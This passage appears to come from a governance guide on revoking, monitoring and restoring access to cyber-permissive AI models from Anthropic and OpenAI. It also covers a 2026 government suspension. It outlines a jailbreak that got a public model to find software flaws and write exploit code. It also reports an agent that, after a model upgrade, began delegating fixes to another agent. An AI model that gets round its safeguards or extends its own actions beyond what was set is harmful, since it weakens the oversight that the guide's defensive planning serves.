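The last row partly answers the earlier question of whether revoking a program's identity also cancels its tokens. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* states that tokens issued before the change remain valid until they expire. The delay matters little with the ten-minute lifetime in Anthropic's guided setup, but with the 24-hour maximum, a thief who copied a token on Friday afternoon might still be using it on Saturday morning. Turning off the programme for the workspace should at least remove such a token's permissive access, but the bank should test this, since Anthropic gives no figure for how long that takes.

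Any active federation rule that points to a service account has to be removed or pointed to another account before the service account can be archived. Anthropic's *Archive Service Account* explains that the company otherwise rejects the archive request, so someone who starts with the account will get an error in the middle of an emergency.

Under OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, tokens last at most one hour and can be renewed only through a new exchange. OpenAI also applies its project and address checks to each request made with a token, so turning off Daybreak for the project should end permissive access even for tokens already issued, after the delay of up to 15 minutes.

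Some companies let programs prove their identity with a digital certificate, which the programs exchange for tokens. OpenAI does not check during the exchange whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it. If the bank cancels a stolen certificate only in its own system, the thief can keep exchanging it for new tokens until the certificate expires. To prevent this, the bank also has to disable the matching service account entry at OpenAI.

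OpenAI publishes approximate delays, mainly so that administrators know how long to wait before testing a change. A company can measure its own delay in an hour by turning off Daybreak on a test project while a harmless script sends a request every ten seconds. The time between the decision to revoke access and the last permissive answer also includes finding someone with the right account, which may take the longest at night.

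Clinton recommends planning off switches at several levels before an incident. In Cowork, for example, one switch disconnects every user from outside systems, including users in the middle of a session. Administrators can also withdraw access from selected groups, or let the agent read data in one system but not change it. The last option would suit an agent that misbehaves in one system but does useful work in others.

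### Getting access back

At the bank, as at the payments company, only the programme owner or the deputy may restore access. For Wednesday's agent, they require a written explanation of the fault and new network rules that allow only addresses on the authorised list. An engineer then repeats the original task on a copy of the app and checks that the agent stops at the link to the supplier. The agent gets a new service account, so any credential left over from the incident is useless.

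The owner should restore access in the reverse order of the steps, starting with one project or one person and widening access only after a quiet period. Friday's project can reopen once the coordinator has found and replaced all its keys. The red team's head does not get his permissive access back, even if the investigation clears him, because his reason for having it ended when he resigned.

If the provider imposed the suspension, the customer has less control. Under OpenAI's cyber rules for its API, a temporary suspension lasts seven days, and a customer that needs access sooner can ask support to restore it. The evidence the bank saved on Thursday would help, since OpenAI can look up a request number and might quickly recognise a wrong setting. With zero retention, the bank would also have to decide whether to show OpenAI the prompts.

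OpenAI's rules for biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5 have been stricter. As of April 2026, OpenAI could not unblock an individual safety identifier once it had blocked it. A company should therefore check which rule applies before assuming that a suspended user will regain access in a week.

Individual Daybreak users who lose access because their security settings no longer qualify must fix the settings, verify their identity again and go through another review. OpenAI does not guarantee approval, and its support staff cannot override a verification decision. Someone who has lost every sign-in method but still has a recovery key must wait 48 hours before completing account recovery, a delay that a spare hardware key avoids.

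Anthropic can, at its sole discretion, narrow access after a policy violation, for instance by leaving a red team with only Defense Access. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules do not set out a separate appeal for a customer who loses access later. The bank would have to use its ordinary contact at Anthropic, and it should know who that is beforehand.

### Reviews when nothing has happened

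The unlisted key had existed since September, and the bank found it only because someone resigned. A regular search would have caught it earlier. The bank decides to run three kinds of review at different intervals, because the facts they check change at different speeds.

Every day, software compares approved users with actual ones. It also compares the number of requests each provider charged for with the number that left the bank's network. The second comparison detected the key on Friday. It would miss requests sent from a machine inside the bank, and staff who work from home must connect through the bank's network, or their legitimate requests will trigger an alert every evening.

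Every month, managers confirm that each person still needs access, and the compliance manager reviews the application forms. Every quarter, the incident lead rehearses a full cut-off, and the owner reviews the alerts. If 200 alerts about spikes have all turned out to be harmless, the bank should raise the threshold or drop the check, because an analyst who has closed that many false alarms will probably close the next alert without much thought.

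Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed quarterly cannot keep up with AI agents, whose abilities change with each new model. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its own incident-response agent to a newer model without changing the agent's tools or permissions. The agent then, for the first time, asked another agent to write a fix for the fault it had been investigating. A human reviewed the fix before it went live. So a model upgrade should trigger a review of every agent that uses the model, even if the customer has changed nothing.

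### Whether monitoring exposes confidential work

A bank's lawyers might object to this monitoring. A red team's prompts describe unfixed weaknesses and may contain customers' records or legal advice, so storing them creates a new target for thieves and lets more people read them. Anthropic heard similar concerns from the companies it consulted, many of which work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or information that could affect share prices. These companies wanted any human reviewer of a flag to be one of their own employees.

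For the bank, much of the answer is to read prompts only when other evidence is not enough. It explained Monday's spike with request counts and a network log, and Thursday's errors with error codes and a settings file, without reading any prompts. It needed the content on Wednesday to find out what the agent had tried to do, and on Friday to investigate the key. The bank could require two-person approval and a record each time someone reads content. OpenAI helps a little by letting only workspace owners, not ordinary administrators, create credentials with sensitive compliance permissions.

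Storing the records with the customer addresses the worry about the provider's staff, but it gives the customer more work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm that chooses this arrangement must staff the alert queue itself. A large bank probably has people for this, but a 40-person company's alerts may go to a mailbox that nobody opens. In that case, human review by the provider would have protected the company better.

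Review by the customer alone also cannot expose a dishonest customer, since a front company would dismiss its own alerts. OpenAI's arrangement keeps a partial check, because OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the customer on that basis.

The objection is strongest for firms that test other companies' systems, because the secrets belong to their clients. Anthropic's exemption from retention covers only internal use, so a testing firm with approval for client work apparently has to accept retention for the work in which confidentiality matters most. The firm should say so in its contracts and let clients refuse. It can also reduce exposure by using code names for clients in prompts, since its monitoring can still check the real addresses in the network log against the authorised list. The code names should hide only the client's identity, and staff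 should still state truthfully in the prompt that the work is an authorised test.

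## June and August 2026: access withdrawn without misuse

An approved organisation can follow every rule and still lose access to a cyber-permissive model. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. In August OpenAI removed some individual researchers from Daybreak Blue because of a mistake in its verification process.

### The order of 12 June

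On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong cyber safeguards and was meant for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any such access and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

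Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. Cloud providers know roughly where a request comes from, but location does not reveal citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that the company had 90 minutes to act, though Anthropic mentioned no deadline in its statement.

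Customers could not have foreseen the order. Lutnick issued it in an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The legal basis was also uncertain. The department had long held that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a licence rule covering every foreign person unprecedented. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

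### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic objected that he gave no specifics. It understood the underlying worry to be a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that someone had found in Fable 5.

Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with the company, according to TechSpot.

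An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described events differently, saying that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

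In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed other departments had not reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter does not require it. The government does not appear to have published its assessment, so no one outside government can compare it with Anthropic's tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports a second cause, that outsiders had gained access to restricted models, as they did in April.

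A more dramatic explanation also circulated. Senator Mark Warner said the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks.

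If Anthropic is right about the cause, approved users lost Mythos 5 because of a weakness in the public model's safeguards. The bypass gave these users no new abilities, since they already had permission to look for flaws. The concern about use by foreign military intelligence would apply more directly to Mythos 5, but nobody has publicly shown that such users had gained access to it.

### Who lost access, and who kept it

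The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also disrupted the US government's own security work. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The official who corrected Warner's story said the agency's red teams lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

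Australia's security agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure had received access about two weeks before the order, and Information Age reported that they lost it too. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* identifies their model as the older Mythos Preview. The reported loss is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the order did not affect any of its other models.

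Some early partners kept the preview. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that two American companies, the security firm Dragos and the network supplier Cisco, confirmed they had kept it, and that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, which first reported the difference in treatment. Anthropic may have withdrawn the preview from foreign partners as a precaution, but no public document explains how it decided.

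Two partners in the same programme, using models with nearly the same name, had different experiences, and probably neither could have predicted its own. A company's programme owner should therefore know the exact model each team uses, which legal entity holds the account, and where that entity is based.

### How access came back

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
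| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them | No customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | A set of US organisations | No customers until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general service | A set of US organisations | Users worldwide |

The letter of 26 June also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so those organisations did not have to check their engineers' nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access first, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Critics called the choice of "trusted"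 organisations unfair and opaque.

Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the department may reimpose a licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

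When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before and passes them to an older model. A company that restarts its tools after an outage should rerun a few known tasks before relying on the results.

Foreign partners waited longer for access. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reported in early July that Australian agencies still lacked Mythos and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

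### OpenAI's verification error in August

OpenAI has published much less about its own mistake. It says on its troubleshooting page that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It accepts that the error was its own and apologises, but does not describe the fault or say how many accounts were affected. There appears to be no reliable figure elsewhere.

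The fault might have led to people being approved with incomplete checks, in which case OpenAI was closing a real gap, or it might have damaged the records of people who had passed. Asking everyone affected to verify again would make sense in either case, so the remedy does not show which happened.

Those who received the email had to reapply, and OpenAI did not promise to restore their access. It reviews these applications under its current requirements, not those in force when the person first joined. Researchers must finish setting up account security before starting the identity check. If OpenAI applied the same sequence in August, affected researchers needed a hardware security key straight away, while colleagues whose accounts worked normally could wait for the general deadline.

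The error affected individual accounts, and organisations go through a separate approval process. But engineers at some companies passed the individual check and use that access for work, perhaps because they started before their employer applied. The company may not know that it depends on their individual access.

### When a hardware key lapses

Individual users can also lose Daybreak access because of their sign-in settings. OpenAI requires them to turn on Advanced Account Security, which calls for two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which must work across devices. For Daybreak, one of the two must be a physical key certified to the current FIDO2 standard, which lets users prove their identity without sending a password.

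A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count. The key must hold a credential that nobody can copy off it, and it must give OpenAI signed information about its model during registration. If the user's browser asks to share that information and the user refuses, OpenAI may not recognise a suitable key.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that the passkey rule would start on 1 September and that anyone who missed it would drop back to standard access. OpenAI has since moved the deadline for existing users to 1 October, according to its help page. Meeting the earlier date does no harm, but a company that copies such dates into its own instructions should check them again shortly before they fall due.

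Daybreak access ends if the user switches off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key on the account. Changing subscription plans can also end it. The user keeps ordinary ChatGPT access and old chats but has to reapply for Daybreak.

Suppose a researcher loses both her only hardware key and the phone that holds her passkey at 6 p.m. on Friday. If she has saved a recovery key and enters it at once, the 48-hour wait lasts until 6 p.m. on Sunday. Starting the recovery does not by itself end her Daybreak approval, but if she removes the lost hardware key before registering a new one, her account no longer qualifies and she has to pass the identity check again. If she has no recovery key or other way to sign in, she might lose the account permanently.

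Employers can cause the same problem by accident. Advanced Account Security is not available for accounts managed through ChatGPT Enterprise or tied to an email domain that a company has verified and claimed. If an engineer at the payments company obtained individual approval with a work address and the IT department later claimed the company's domain, the engineer might no longer be able to meet the rule. Joining a Business workspace does not exempt anyone from it. Before changing its domain settings, the company should ask whether anyone has individual Daybreak approval and move any work done under it to the organisation's own access.

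### Whether a provider should cut access first and explain later

A real bypass does more damage the longer it stays open, and attackers might learn it from a detailed public warning. Advance notice could also prompt someone with a stolen login to finish quickly. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

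Withdrawing access quickly can hurt defenders. In *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and that the halt left them less time to do so. She also warned that blunt restrictions can push staff into workarounds that are harder to monitor. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban.

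Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the two weeks without Mythos 5. Anthropic's survey of its partners counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, which gives a crude estimate of about 15,000 a fortnight if they were spread evenly. The true effect was probably much smaller, because some partners kept the preview and others could look for the same flaws later. But a delay in finding flaws still matters when attackers are searching the same software.

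The benefit is just as uncertain. If weaker public models could do everything the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to do, disabling Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they let the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to obtain. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since it seems to have needed little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

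Such a scale would help officials decide how fast to act, though a company that scores its own jailbreaks has a reason to score them low. The scale could not have settled the June dispute if the government was relying on intelligence it had not shared.

The government could have acted quickly without cutting off so many people. The exemption of 26 June shows that Commerce was willing to let listed organisations, including their foreign staff, keep the model. If it had agreed such a list with Anthropic beforehand, the defenders on it could have kept working through those two weeks. Officials might reply that the April incident left them little reason to trust Anthropic's control over who used its restricted models, which is a fair reason to check the list but a weak one for not having a list.

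A provider can more easily justify cutting off access quickly than failing to explain why. Within an hour, it can usually tell users whether it suspects them, whether the cause is a legal order, a security flaw or an internal mistake, and when it will next write. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this. Anthropic provided most of this information on the night of 12 June, although it could not say when the models would return. OpenAI told its researchers that the fault was its own, which cleared them of suspicion, but they also needed to know how long the review would take so they could decide whether to wait or find another tool.

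### Preparing for a sudden loss

An organisation cannot prevent a government order or a provider's mistake, so it has to plan for them. The payments company starts by listing the work that depends on its permissive model. It builds the list from the programs and people that call the model, because staff tend to forget automated jobs. The company has Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Defense Access, which gives it some choice.

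| Work | If Daybreak Red stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning new code | Ordinary models may block part of the scan | A conventional scanner, with an ordinary model for code review |
| Confirming reported flaws | Engineers test by hand | Claude under Defense Access |
| Writing exploits for a planned test | The test stalls | Engineers write a few; the rest waits |
| Analysing malware in an incident | The investigation slows down | Claude under Defense Access, then an outside response firm |

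Suppose the company receives 30 reported flaws a week and an engineer needs three hours to check each one by hand. If its twelve engineers can each spare five hours a week, they can check 20 a week. After a two-week outage, 20 flaws would remain unchecked. The company should decide in advance which to check first, probably those in systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

Defense Access might prevent the backlog. But both providers are subject to the same government, and on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. At least one fallback for urgent work should therefore not depend on a hosted model. It could use open-weight models run on the company's own machines, or skilled people with conventional tools. A company with only one provider should apply to a second before it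 needs the access, because Anthropic's decisions on Red Team Access take more than two weeks.

The company should record which model ran each scan, because if a weaker fallback model finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the code is safe. It should repeat the important scans when access returns. It can practise switching to the fallback during the quarterly rehearsal in which the incident lead cuts off access.

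The team should also save its work outside the provider's service as it goes, including prompts, results, the list of systems already tested and the remaining steps. A red team also needs written instructions, prepared before the test starts, for removing every tool and account it places on the target, so that someone can clean up without the model if access to it ends partway through. Keeping copies of the application and approval email, along with the organisation and project IDs, makes it easier to reapply or ask for support.

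The organisation needs a named contact at each provider, and the deputy should have the details too. For an organisation's Daybreak access, the contact is the OpenAI account team; an individual has to reply to the notice or write to support. The contact should be able to say quickly whether the problem is limited to the organisation and which of its accounts are affected. Anthropic's public statement in June would have settled the first question, so whoever is on call should check the provider's announcements before searching for a wrong setting.

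A future, narrower order might require a provider to separate users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls for this. Anthropic mainly checks an organisation's business, not its staff, so it would probably have to rely on customers to report their staff's nationalities. A customer's lawyers should decide whether it may collect this information and who may see it. Export rules exclude lawful US residents from the definition of a foreign person, even if they hold a foreign passport.

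Contract terms can help with notice, but only to a degree. OpenAI's participant terms already let it suspend trusted access at its sole discretion, and no provider can promise warning of an order it has not yet received. A large customer could reasonably ask for these terms:

- a message to a named person as soon as the law allows, giving the type of cause and whether the customer is under suspicion;
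- continued access to its stored work for a fixed period, even if the model is unavailable;
- a reduction in any minimum spending commitment for the days lost;
- several months' notice before the provider retires a model for commercial or technical reasons.

Providers already give notice of planned retirements. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it will remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. A small company can seldom negotiate the other terms, but it can control what it promises its own customers. If it agrees to deliver a security test by a certain day, the contract should describe the work without naming the model, and the schedule should leave enough time for people to finish by hand.
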